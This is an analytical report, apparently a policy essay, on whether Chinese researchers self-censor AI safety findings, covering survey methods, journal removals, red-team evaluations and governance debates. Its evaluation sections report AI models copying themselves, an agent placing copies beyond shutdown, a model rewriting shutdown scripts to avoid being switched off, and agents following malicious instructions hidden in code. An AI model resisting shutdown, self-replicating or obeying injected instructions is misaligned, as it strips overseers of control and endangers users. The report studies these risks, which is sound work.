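It's unclear how much of the difference between these results reflects a change in opinion. According to Nicholson and Huang, a face-to-face survey in 2012–13 found that people exaggerated their trust in the central government by 4 points, while an online survey found a gap of 28 points for national leaders. The 4-point gap may be too small, because some respondents in face-to-face surveys count the statements on their fingers, which lets the interviewer see their answers. But people who fear online surveillance may also distrust list experiments, in which case all the gaps are too small.

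Even so, most of the people who express support seem to mean it. If everyone who trusts the central government says so when asked, 85% of those who claimed to trust it in 2018 were sincere (76.7 divided by 90.4). On the same assumption, only 62% of those who claimed to support removing the term limit were sincere. If researchers behave similarly, a Chinese paper that praises the government's general approach to AI is reasonably good evidence of what its author thinks, but praise for a controversial decision is weaker evidence.

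That assumption is very uncertain because these experiments asked ordinary citizens about political leaders. They didn't ask scientists whether they would publish a test result under their own names. Researchers tend to be educated and fairly well paid, but the evidence on whether such people are more cautious is mixed. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents, and Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes exaggerated their trust while people with low incomes did not. The 2020 surveys found no consistent difference by income. A different method, based on which political questions people decline to answer, suggests that older people and those outside the Party are more cautious.

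Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* describes an experiment in Kazakhstan, another authoritarian state, that tested whether surveillance causes self-censorship and in whom. As the title indicates, surveillance silences informed people, which makes it harder to learn from experts.

Political interference also makes such research difficult in China. Chen, Xie and colleagues, a team of Chinese researchers, surveyed Weibo users about censorship for *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022). After two days, the Chinese survey platform stopped the questionnaire because it contained politically sensitive questions. The team moved to an American platform, and Weibo suspended the accounts of two researchers who had shared the link. About 90% of the respondents who used Weibo said they had censored themselves, but 70% of the sample were aged 18 to 24, and people angry about censorship were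 probably especially keen to take part. A survey of AI researchers about withheld safety findings could well meet the same obstacles.

### Counting what scholars publish

Counting publications doesn't require anyone to admit anything. Besides interviewing scholars, Leng and Plantan compared publications from the United States and China between 1985 and 2022. According to idw, people rather than software sorted the more than 5,000 publications into categories. People can recognise a paper about a protest even if its author avoided the word.

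Comparing Chinese publications with American ones helps to separate political pressure from changes in academic fashion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of publications in each country were about labour protests in 2010, and that by 2020 the share was 9% in the United States and 3% in China. If scholars had just lost interest in the subject, both shares should have fallen by similar amounts, so most of the Chinese decline must have another cause. That could be self-censorship, but Chinese funders may also have changed their priorities, or editors may have rejected papers that scholars were willing to publish. If scholars in the United States also avoid the subject to protect their visas, the comparison understates the effect of political pressure.

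Topics can become sensitive at different times. Decoding China's *Academic freedom* dates the retreat of human rights scholars to after 2015, and says censors have repeatedly targeted economists since 2022. An economist could therefore have kept publishing for years after human rights scholars began to withdraw. AI safety researchers may be in the position economists were in before 2022, or the state's interest in AI may continue to protect them.

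The publications Leng and Plantan studied can't settle this, because they are about social science and end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Frontier AI safety is also so new that there is hardly any earlier period to compare with recent years. If Chinese researchers avoided criticising the AI regulator from the start, counting publications would not show a decline in criticism.

### Papers that disappear after publication

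Removals are easier to study than self-censorship because they leave a list of missing papers. In August 2017, Cambridge University Press announced that it had complied with a request from Chinese authorities to block access in China to more than 300 items from *The China Quarterly*, a leading journal. It reversed the decision within days after an outcry.

In *Academic Censorship in China*, Wong and Kwong (2019) compared the blocked items with others in the journal. After removing duplicates, they counted 304 blocked items, including 167 book reviews and 116 research articles. Over 40% concerned Mao Zedong or the Cultural Revolution, and around 15% concerned the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

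The censors seem to have searched titles and abstracts for keywords and then adjusted the results by hand. They blocked an article about Deng Xiaoping as a statesman, which mentioned Tiananmen in its abstract, but did not block other articles in the same series. They missed an article that called the events of 1989 the "June Fourth Incident". They left an article about parades in Tiananmen Square in the 1950s available, which suggests that a person had checked it.

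If censors treated AI papers this way, a researcher could protect a paper by giving it a bland title and abstract. The finding would remain in the text, but international assessors who rely on keyword searches for papers on loss of control might miss it, just as the censors would.

Springer Nature, another large publisher, admitted in November 2017 that it had removed more than a thousand articles from its sites in China. In *Can academic publishers resist self-censorship in China?*, Cooper (2022) compared what publishers' websites showed to visitors with British and Chinese internet addresses. He estimated that publishers had suppressed more than 28,000 records on platforms accessible in China.

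The missing items included recent work on Xi's leadership and China's handling of COVID-19, but also books about Korean cinema and religious freedom in India. One was a criminology article on the presumption of innocence that contained no obviously sensitive keywords. Some absences may have nothing to do with censorship, and 28,000 may be a small fraction of what these publishers offer. Some publishers defended the removals by saying they affected only about 1% of content. Many Chinese scholars can reach the missing papers through virtual private networks, though at greater personal risk.

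These removals may also explain why an argument is missing from Chinese papers. A researcher in Shanghai who never responds to a British article criticising China's AI rules may not have been able to open it.

Papers by Chinese scholars also disappear. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China’s tech deficiencies get deleted?* describes one that credited China for its scientific publications and funding of innovative companies, but found that the country lagged in research citations and patent quality. The article calls the paper evenhanded. The paper's deletion suggests that even a balanced assessment can cause trouble if, like many red-team findings, it makes Chinese technology look weak.

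Deletions also make it harder to count publications accurately. The historian Glenn Tiffert found that 11% of the content was missing from the digital versions of two Chinese law journals of the 1950s, according to the Lowy Institute. Anyone counting articles in those versions could wrongly conclude that the deleted ones were never published. Researchers who study AI safety should therefore save Chinese papers as soon as they appear, as King and colleagues did with social media posts before censors could delete them.

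### A list of unwelcome words in the United States

The best evidence that political pressure changes what academics write comes from the United States. In January 2025, the federal government began screening research grants under several executive orders. The following month, the press reported that federal agencies were flagging words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis" in grant applications and other documents. Using a flagged word didn't automatically mean losing a grant, but by January 2026 the government had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants from the National Science Foundation.

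In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) treat these events as a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control affects some people more than others. They collected 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists often release working papers before journals review them, so the release dates are close to when the papers were written.

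The main comparison is between American universities that depend on the federal government for an above-median share of their research spending and those that depend on it less. A paper counted as exposed if at least half of its authors worked at the more dependent universities. British papers provided a second comparison.

Economists use many of the flagged words in technical senses, such as "equity" for company shares. A language model therefore checked whether each flagged word in an abstract referred to gender, race or the environment. Before 2025, the share of abstracts that used a flagged word in this way followed similar trends at both groups of universities. Afterwards, it fell by 2.7 percentage points in exposed papers relative to other American papers. If the policy had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. About 11% of all papers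 in the dataset used a flagged word in this way, so the fall is equivalent to roughly a quarter of that share.

Exposed American papers showed a similar fall of 3.0 points compared with British papers, though the evidence is weaker. Papers from the less dependent American universities showed no clear change compared with British ones, so it is unlikely that American economists as a whole were losing interest in these subjects.

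The result is weaker in some tests. When Rohner and colleagues followed individual economists and classified them by their own university instead of their team's, the estimated fall was only 1.2 points and could easily be due to chance. They also found no drop in the use of flagged words when they ignored what the words meant.

Rohner and colleagues think cancelled grants are unlikely to be the main explanation for the change. An economist who loses the money for a study of women's wages may be unable to finish it, which isn't self-censorship, but only 17.7% of the American papers acknowledged money from any federal agency, and the effect persisted when they excluded those papers. The government also screened only grants and agency documents, not working papers.

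They also considered whether the universities were responsible. Many had closed diversity offices or removed related language from their websites, and some had announced layoffs or hiring freezes. Allowing for these measures barely changed the estimate, and there was no further decline after a university announced financial trouble. Administrators may still have applied pressure privately. An economist who drops a word because the dean might object is still self-censoring, but the threat comes from the university rather than directly from Washington.

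It is less clear whether economists changed their subjects or only their language. About half of the estimated fall came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, but that half could be due to chance. In environmental research, the flagged words became less common while the share of papers on the subject barely changed, so economists may have kept the topic and changed the words. Scholars of China also report rewording projects more often than dropping them.

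Job security did not seem to help either. The estimated effect was about as large for senior economists as for junior ones, though Rohner and colleagues suggest that juniors may be both more vulnerable and more committed to these topics.

Self-censorship evidently requires neither an authoritarian state nor a severe penalty. The economists mostly risked losing money, and often it was their university's. In the model, even a small personal risk can outweigh the benefit of keeping a word that is easy to replace. The Shanghai researcher has the same reason to reword an abstract, but also risks an exit ban or, in an extreme case, prison. Those risks could also deter the researcher from publishing a finding that no rewording would make safe.

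Although penalties are harsher in China, a new rule there would not necessarily have a larger effect. Rohner and colleagues measured how much economists changed their behavior after a policy change, not how much they were already holding back. If Chinese researchers have avoided a subject for years, a new threat may change very little.

### How to test Chinese AI safety papers

The same design could show whether Chinese AI researchers responded to the rules of autumn 2026. AI researchers, like economists, often post papers online before a journal or conference accepts them, so a change in what they write should show up quickly. Choosing what to count is difficult because China has published no list of unwelcome words.

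One option is to count red-team papers whose abstracts name a Chinese model that failed a safety test. A fall in how often abstracts do this would be better evidence of fear than a fall in how many papers release attack code. If fewer authors shared attack code after the government proposed export controls on it, they might simply be preparing to obey the law, but naming a model discloses no controlled technology. Similarly, the American evidence is stronger because the word list didn't apply to working papers.

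The comparison group could be researchers in Singapore or Britain who test the same open-weight models. Suppose the share of papers naming a Chinese model that failed falls from 20% to 14% among authors in mainland China, but only from 20% to 19% in the comparison group. The mainland share has fallen by 5 percentage points more. If the models had simply become safer, both shares should have fallen by similar amounts. Comparing mainland laboratories that depend heavily on state money with those that don't would come closer to the American study.

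To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect with this test, researchers would need about 2,000 papers from each group before the change and 2,000 from each afterwards. With 300 in each of the four sets, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Mainland teams may not publish enough red-team papers, in which case researchers could include all papers that evaluate AI models.

Order No. 841 and the proposed export controls came only a month apart, so it would be hard to tell which of them had caused a change. Chinese companies may also have started asking testers for more time to fix flaws. Researchers should report only totals, because a list of papers that seemed to have become more cautious could draw officials' attention to the authors. Wong and Kwong similarly kept their descriptions of censored articles vague to protect the people who wrote them.

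No well-known study of this kind covers Chinese AI safety papers. It is also too early to judge the effect of the autumn rules. Order No. 841 has been in force for less than three months, while Rohner and colleagues had a year and a half of papers from after the policy change they studied. Researchers could start saving papers now and choose their measures before they know the results.

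## Published Chinese safety research and red-team findings

Chinese researchers publish a lot about severe risks from AI, including unfavorable test results for named Chinese models. They seldom publish accounts of accidents inside AI companies, tests of the government's own systems, or disputes between safety staff and their employers. Fear could explain those gaps, but so could commercial secrecy and a shortage of independent funding.

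### How much they publish, and on what

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers on frontier AI safety a month over the previous six months, up from 6 a month over the seven months before that. The July 2026 edition counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). April 2026 may have been unusual, but output seems to have more than tripled in two years.

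The 2024 edition's counting rules were fairly strict. A paper had to study large models or AI models for science, and Concordia AI excluded work on keeping hackers out of AI systems, so the double meaning of anquan did not inflate the total. But not all the authors worked for Chinese institutions. The leading groups included Microsoft's research lab in Asia, whose staff don't answer to a university's Party committee.

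Concordia AI counted 11 leading groups in 2024 and 28 in 2026. Twenty of the 28 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten. In 2024 a group counted as leading if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three of the papers. If Concordia AI kept that threshold, some groups will have passed it only because researchers were publishing more overall.

In 2024 the most common topic was alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Researchers also studied attacks on models' safeguards, misuse in chemistry and biology, and tests for power-seeking, though few tried to explain what happens inside the largest models. They can work on these topics without expressing an opinion about the government. Perry's account of rewards would predict this kind of growth in a field the state supports, and the count would be the same if researchers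 were cutting criticism from their papers.

### Tests for misuse

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should stop developing or deploying it until the risk is under control.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied these thresholds to 18 models, eight of them from DeepSeek and Alibaba. None crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. A state-backed laboratory has therefore said publicly when a company should halt a model, but given these results, it didn't have to tell any particular Chinese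 company to do so.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests with 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. It measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously in 32 isolated practice environments. Seventeen required the model to break into a single vulnerable machine. The rest involved several machines, break-ins in sequence, or a working firewall. Each model had up to five attempts at each task.

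On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more danger, two American models scored highest, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.335 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Alibaba's Qwen3-max was the best Chinese attacker at 0.190, and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored only 0.063. The Chinese models looked safer here because they were less capable. Liu and colleagues write in their discussion that no model got past a firewall, but their table lists one success in three for each of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1, and the overall scores include those successes.

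CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, has tested how readily coding models help people who ask for attack code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises the results for 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced prompts to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time. CAICT rated one model as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

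These are serious findings about Chinese products, but readers usually can't tell which product did badly. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI, notes that CAICT anonymises most of its results. Even so, at least five of Alibaba's models must have been medium or high risk, because nine of the 15 models were Alibaba's and CAICT rated only four of the 15 better than medium risk.

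CAICT also names models sometimes. In its November 2025 report, it names DeepSeek's R1 as the model whose reasoning touched on sensitive categories 6% of the time and which Peking University researchers could send into endless reasoning. But it describes another model, whose harmful output tripled under attack, only as a domestic reasoning model released in 2025. Evidently no rule forbids naming a Chinese model in a Chinese-language report, though CAICT seems to prefer not to.

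CAICT may keep its results anonymous because it wants companies to cooperate. Companies register voluntarily for its tests and receive certificates, and fewer would do so if they expected to appear at the bottom of a public ranking. UK AISI, Britain's state evaluator, also avoids a ranking in the main chart of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which shows the best result so far in each field. But CAICT didn't need permission to test open-source coding models, so wanting cooperation explains the anonymity only if CAICT was thinking about future tests.

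The topics CAICT tests have changed too. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, covered models' tendency to seek power and their hostility to humanity. A year later, it published results only on hallucinations, or made-up facts, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In February 2026 it added deception and loss of control to its benchmark, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, so the results may take a while to appear. Limited resources or changing priorities explain this history better than a ban does, although the 2025 results alone might have suggested that loss of control had become too sensitive.

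Concordia AI itself is much more willing to name individual developers. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform scores the dangerous capabilities and safeguards of models from 15 developers and tracks a risk index in each of four fields. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest index recorded so far had risen within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The biological risk index of Tencent's Hunyuan models had risen steeply. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early in the misuse fields and then declined.

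The platform also tested models against 31 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safeguards). Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. A Beijing organisation therefore publicly reported that two American companies had better safeguards than any Chinese company. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, covered the platform, which it is unlikely to have done if the subject were forbidden.

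Concordia AI found that by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Xi attended. In August it announced the alarming result that the risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may measure risk differently, so the danger has not necessarily grown as much as the indices have.

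### Tests for loss of control

The best-known Chinese claim about loss of control came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves. They gave each model software tools and told it to replicate without further human help. Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in nine. In a 2025 follow-up paper, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems had succeeded.

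The first paper's title says that AI has "surpassed the self-replicating red line", which is more than the experiment supports. The models' files were already on the machine, and the researchers had asked for a copy. Copying files and starting a program is routine work for a capable coding model. A model escaping from a company would also have to reach guarded files, find and pay for computers, and avoid detection. Britain's AI Security Institute tested such steps separately in its 2025 RepliBench study and concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

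The Fudan paper is useful evidence of what researchers can publish, whatever its scientific merits. It made an extreme claim about loss of control and reported that an Alibaba model did worse than an American one, yet no penalty for the researchers is publicly known. Any bias here is towards exaggeration, since dramatic titles attract readers everywhere.

Liu and colleagues tested whether models would replicate without being told to. An AI agent had to keep an online service available while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of it. DeepSeek-V3 started new copies in 90% of trials, and in 50% it created a separate copy beyond the reach of the shutdowns. Both figures were 70% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But copying was a sensible way to do the assigned job, so the results are weak evidence of whether the models would try to preserve themselves for other reasons.

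In another experiment, agents looking for software online came across code with malicious instructions hidden in it. The team ran 371 such cases, then repeated them after reminding the agents that outside code might be unsafe. The figures show how often each agent went ahead and used the malicious code:

| Model | Developer | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | Google (US) | 95% | 3% |
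| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 86% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 84% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai (China) | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba (China) | 94% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax (China) | 82% | 66% |
| Grok-4 | xAI (US) | 94% | 70% |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | ByteDance (China) | 88% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot (China) | 88% | 87% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance (China) | 89% | 89% |

The reminder worked very well on three of the four American models and much less well on all six Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues published these figures but don't point out the difference, commenting only that reminders help many models and leave some risk. They may have wanted to spare Chinese companies, or they may have thought nationality irrelevant to a technical question. Elsewhere they single out two Chinese models, Kimi-K2 and Seed-OSS, for behaving worse after a similar reminder, which makes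 the first explanation less likely.

### What companies publish about their own models

In November 2026, DeepSeek let outsiders publish unflattering results about its model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) was a commissioned study, but the two sides agreed the fee in advance and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. To avoid being switched off, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without external safeguards and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

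Jailbreaks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External safeguards recovered part of the loss, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the leading models in all five fields tested, which was good news for DeepSeek. A company that expected much worse results might not have paid for a public report, so the study doesn't show what a typical Chinese developer would allow.

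DeepSeek said little about safety when it released R1 in January 2025. According to an editorial in *Nature*, which published a version of the R1 paper that September, the company added a section on safety tests after a referee pointed out the lack of information about them. The tests included jailbreaks and 1,120 of DeepSeek's own questions, half in Chinese and half in English. DeepSeek compared R1 with rivals including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and judged the model on its own to be moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It admitted that a jailbreak could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that others could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

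DeepSeek did not discuss R1's flaws in the January version of its paper, but it did in the *Nature* version after a referee asked. Nothing suggests that the company's political risks had fallen in the meantime. It had probably left the flaws out because it saw no advantage in including them, though a reader of the January version alone might have suspected that it was afraid to discuss them.

Most Chinese models are released without any safety disclosure. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results by the time of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have tested models privately,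 and the count gives old models the same weight as the latest ones, so the 3.6% figure is a poor guide to how they handle their most powerful systems.

How much companies disclose also doesn't depend only on their country. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* found that the Chinese company Z.ai and the American company xAI had both begun to share more about how they assess risks, joining Anthropic, OpenAI and London-based Google DeepMind. Its reviewers thought the disclosures still fell short and that external reviews were far from independent.

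### Who names whom

| Work | Publisher | Language | Names Chinese models? | Criticises a Chinese company by name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reports, including Liu and colleagues | Shanghai AI Laboratory, state-backed | English | Yes, eight in each edition's main list | Reports bad results for named models, without blaming the companies |
| Risk monitoring platform | Concordia AI, social enterprise | Chinese and English | Yes | Names model families whose risks have risen |
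| DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment | Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | English | Yes | Yes, with the company's agreement |
| Coding model tests | CAICT, under the industry ministry | Chinese | Names the companies, but mostly not the model behind each result | No |
| R1 paper in *Nature* | DeepSeek | English | Yes, its own and Alibaba's | Admits weaknesses in its own model |
| Self-replication papers | Fudan University | English | Yes, including Alibaba's | Reports the result, without blaming the company |

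These publications suggest that reflecting badly on the regulator that approved a model doesn't by itself make a red-team finding too dangerous to publish. Even a state-backed laboratory reports that Chinese models fail safety tests. But none of the six works sets out to judge the regulator, so they provide little evidence about the risk of adding a sentence that does.

The results that don't name the models tested come from a government body writing in Chinese, while most of those that do are in English. Six works are too few to tell whether the language or the publisher explains the difference. The Chinese version of Concordia AI's platform also names models.

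Foreign tests of the same open-weight models can help show whether Chinese researchers withhold findings on certain topics. In an invented example, foreign teams find 40 flaws, 30 concerning cyberattacks and 10 concerning political filters. Chinese teams have already published 15 of the cyberattack flaws and none of the political ones. If they were equally likely to publish any of the 40, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. A general reluctance to publish flaws would therefore not explain the split, though a lack of interest in political filters could.

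### Incidents, staff disputes and state systems

American companies publish some reports of real misuse of their models. In February 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media, apparently for Chinese security services. Comparable reports by Chinese companies about their own users are not well known. Publishing one could be dangerous, because a company that found police or intelligence officers misusing its model might expose a state secret by reporting it. But that wouldn't stop the company from reporting on ordinary fraudsters, so fear of the state can't be the only reason such reports aren't well known.

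Commercial secrecy better explains silence about ordinary incidents. It fits with university researchers in China publishing on models whose makers stay silent. It fits less well with the greater openness of companies in California, but they are more open partly because of a state law. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information when they release a new one. Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming and rely largely on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, according to an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan that ChinAI cites.

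A Chinese company that reports an accident to a ministry may have done everything the rules require. The government then knows about the accident, but other developers and international assessors don't, even though nobody was afraid to report it.

Disputes between staff and employers are also easier to find in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure from employees who reportedly worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely, according to a picture caption in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). No similar protest at a Chinese AI company is well known. Chinese technology workers have protested about other things, most famously in 2019, when programmers used the American website GitHub to campaign against 72-hour working weeks. Staff at Chinese AI companies may be less worried about their models, which are generally less capable than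 the best American ones, or they may keep quiet for fear of losing their jobs or permission to travel. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

None of the six works tests an AI system that Chinese police, courts, censors or soldiers use. The researchers may simply have lacked access, and military systems are just as closed elsewhere. But in Britain, the police let Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observe trials of live facial recognition in London, and in 2019 the two reported that they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. A Chinese team would need both similar access and the freedom to publish an embarrassing result, and when no paper appears, outsiders can't tell which was missing.

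Chinese agencies have publicised flaws in at least one foreign-made AI product. In early 2026 the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent created by an Austrian programmer. According to Concordia AI, posts about the security ministry's guide drew over a million views on one social network. The warnings show that officials are willing to alarm the public about AI when no Chinese company or government body is at fault. They don't prove that agencies treat foreign products more harshly, because the warnings helped people who had installed the program.

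A shortage of money may explain the lack of independent watchdogs. Nick Corvino, whose essay EconoTimes cites, describes independent AI safety researchers in China as having "basically no money", and argues that philanthropy is limited and that the rules favour established institutions. A foreign charity must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. The government's rules are therefore partly responsible when critics stay silent because they can't find a salary.

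### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials raise severe AI risks themselves, so the subject as such is clearly not forbidden. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Xi said AI must remain under human control during a visit to Washington in September 2026. Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator also drew attention that month to loss of control and to biological risks from AI. The official summary of an April 2025 meeting of China's leaders had already used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges", which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* identifies as new in government statements about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also saw China beginning to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks.

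Prominent experts go into more detail. At the 2025 World AI Conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor, said in a lecture that this threat had risen from low to medium and that deception by models was becoming more prominent. An expert report for the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises, even mentions risks to human survival.

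This makes it unlikely that a general taboo explains gaps in research on loss of control. Some people in official institutions consider the risk less urgent. In its report, CAICT calls it very severe but unlikely in the near term, gives it medium-to-low priority, and recommends long-term monitoring. A researcher who agrees with that assessment has a sincere reason to work on something else.

Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), and official warnings reflect that view. When American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Huang Tiejun had signed a letter calling for a pause in 2023, before Beijing took that position publicly. A Chinese scientist can still warn that AI may escape human control,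 but arguing that everyone should slow down now means contradicting the foreign ministry.

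## Published Chinese argument about AI governance

Chinese scholars disagree in public about how the government should regulate AI, and some want stricter rules than it has adopted. They argue about which models companies may release, who should pay when a model causes damage, and what a future AI law should contain. It is harder for them to argue that the state itself uses AI in harmful ways, partly because official standards treat political control as a form of safety.

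### Open-weight models

On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its new model, Kimi K3. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes how Chinese scholars disagree about such releases.

Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei defended open weights in a journal article that June. They argue that countries adopting free Chinese models will come to accept Chinese technical standards, and that US law has no good way to stop the models from spreading. They also see a security benefit at home. A ministry using a closed Chinese model would keep its data in the country, but the model's owner could cut off the service, whereas nobody can take back an open model that the ministry runs on its own computers.

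Zhang wants stricter rules for riskier models. Huang Li goes further in another 2026 article and proposes a list of models that companies may not release openly. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems or work out how to make components of chemical or biological weapons. Read literally, the rule on vulnerabilities could stop leading Chinese companies from openly releasing their best models, since a good coding model can find vulnerabilities.

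Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested a middle position at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Developers would only have to register ordinary open-source technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed.

An engineer at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights currently changes little. The engineer argued that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one country that does, the United States, has better models of its own. This argument works better against worries about rival states than against Huang's worry about weapons, because a terrorist would need only one running copy and could rent the computers.

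Huang's proposal implies that the government currently allows releases that could help people make weapons, yet a major state research fund supported the work. Scholars can evidently tell Beijing that its policy is too lax, at least if they phrase the criticism as a proposal. This fits Logogram's description of experts having leeway until the leadership decides. That leeway may be ending, because by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the general public.

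Officials may also tolerate the debate because it doesn't bind them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a 2025 newsletter article, describes intense academic debate about AI governance that appears to have little influence on policy.

### A future law, liability and jobs

Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led a group that drafted a Model Law on AI. Cheung and Wang stress that it is independent research that the legislature did not commission, and that its full title has always included the words "expert draft for suggestions". The first version, in August 2023, proposed a new national AI office and a list of high-risk AI activities that would need a licence. In March 2024 another group, including the law professor Zhang Linghan, published its own draft, with extra duties for what it called critical AI.

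Anyone who proposes a new regulator presumably thinks the existing arrangement could be better. But they don't have to write that the Cyberspace Administration is doing a bad job, so readers have to guess what they think of the agency.

Scholars disagree more directly about liability. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a drug. Wang Liming of Renmin University argued in 2023 that providers of generative AI should generally be liable only if they were at fault, so the patient would have to show that the company was careless. Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law argued in 2024 for updating product liability to cover AI. The patient would then need to show only that the system was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

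The Hangzhou Internet Court preferred the fault approach in a case that Chinese media reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court rejected the user's claim.

Scholars also criticise court rulings on AI. After the Beijing Internet Court decided in 2023 that a user owned the copyright in a picture made with AI, Wang Qian of East China University of Political Science and Law kept arguing in law journals that such pictures don't qualify for copyright. A court is part of the state, but this dispute has no obvious bearing on the Party's authority.

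AI's effect on jobs is a fairly safe subject because officials raise it too. In March 2025 Liu Qingfeng, who chairs the AI company iFlyTek and sits in the national legislature, proposed special insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. Arguing that workers should form their own unions to resist automation would be much riskier, because China permits only the official union federation.

Protecting minors is an even safer topic. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring a guardian's consent for children to use AI for emotional companionship. Scholars who call for protecting children are agreeing with the government, so their articles are poor evidence of how freely they could disagree with it.

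### TC260's safety frameworks

TC260, the standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration, has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped write the latest version.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) think version 2.0 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* is aimed mainly at Chinese companies and officials. Their evidence is that TC260 began turning version 1.0 into technical standards within months. If they are right, the warnings about catastrophic risk in version 2.0 serve more than a diplomatic purpose. The Chinese text of version 3.0 (2026) is considerably more specific about how models might escape control.

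| Version | Released | Main content or additions | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Sorts risks into those inherent in AI, those from its use and indirect effects on society | Mentions self-aware AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario |
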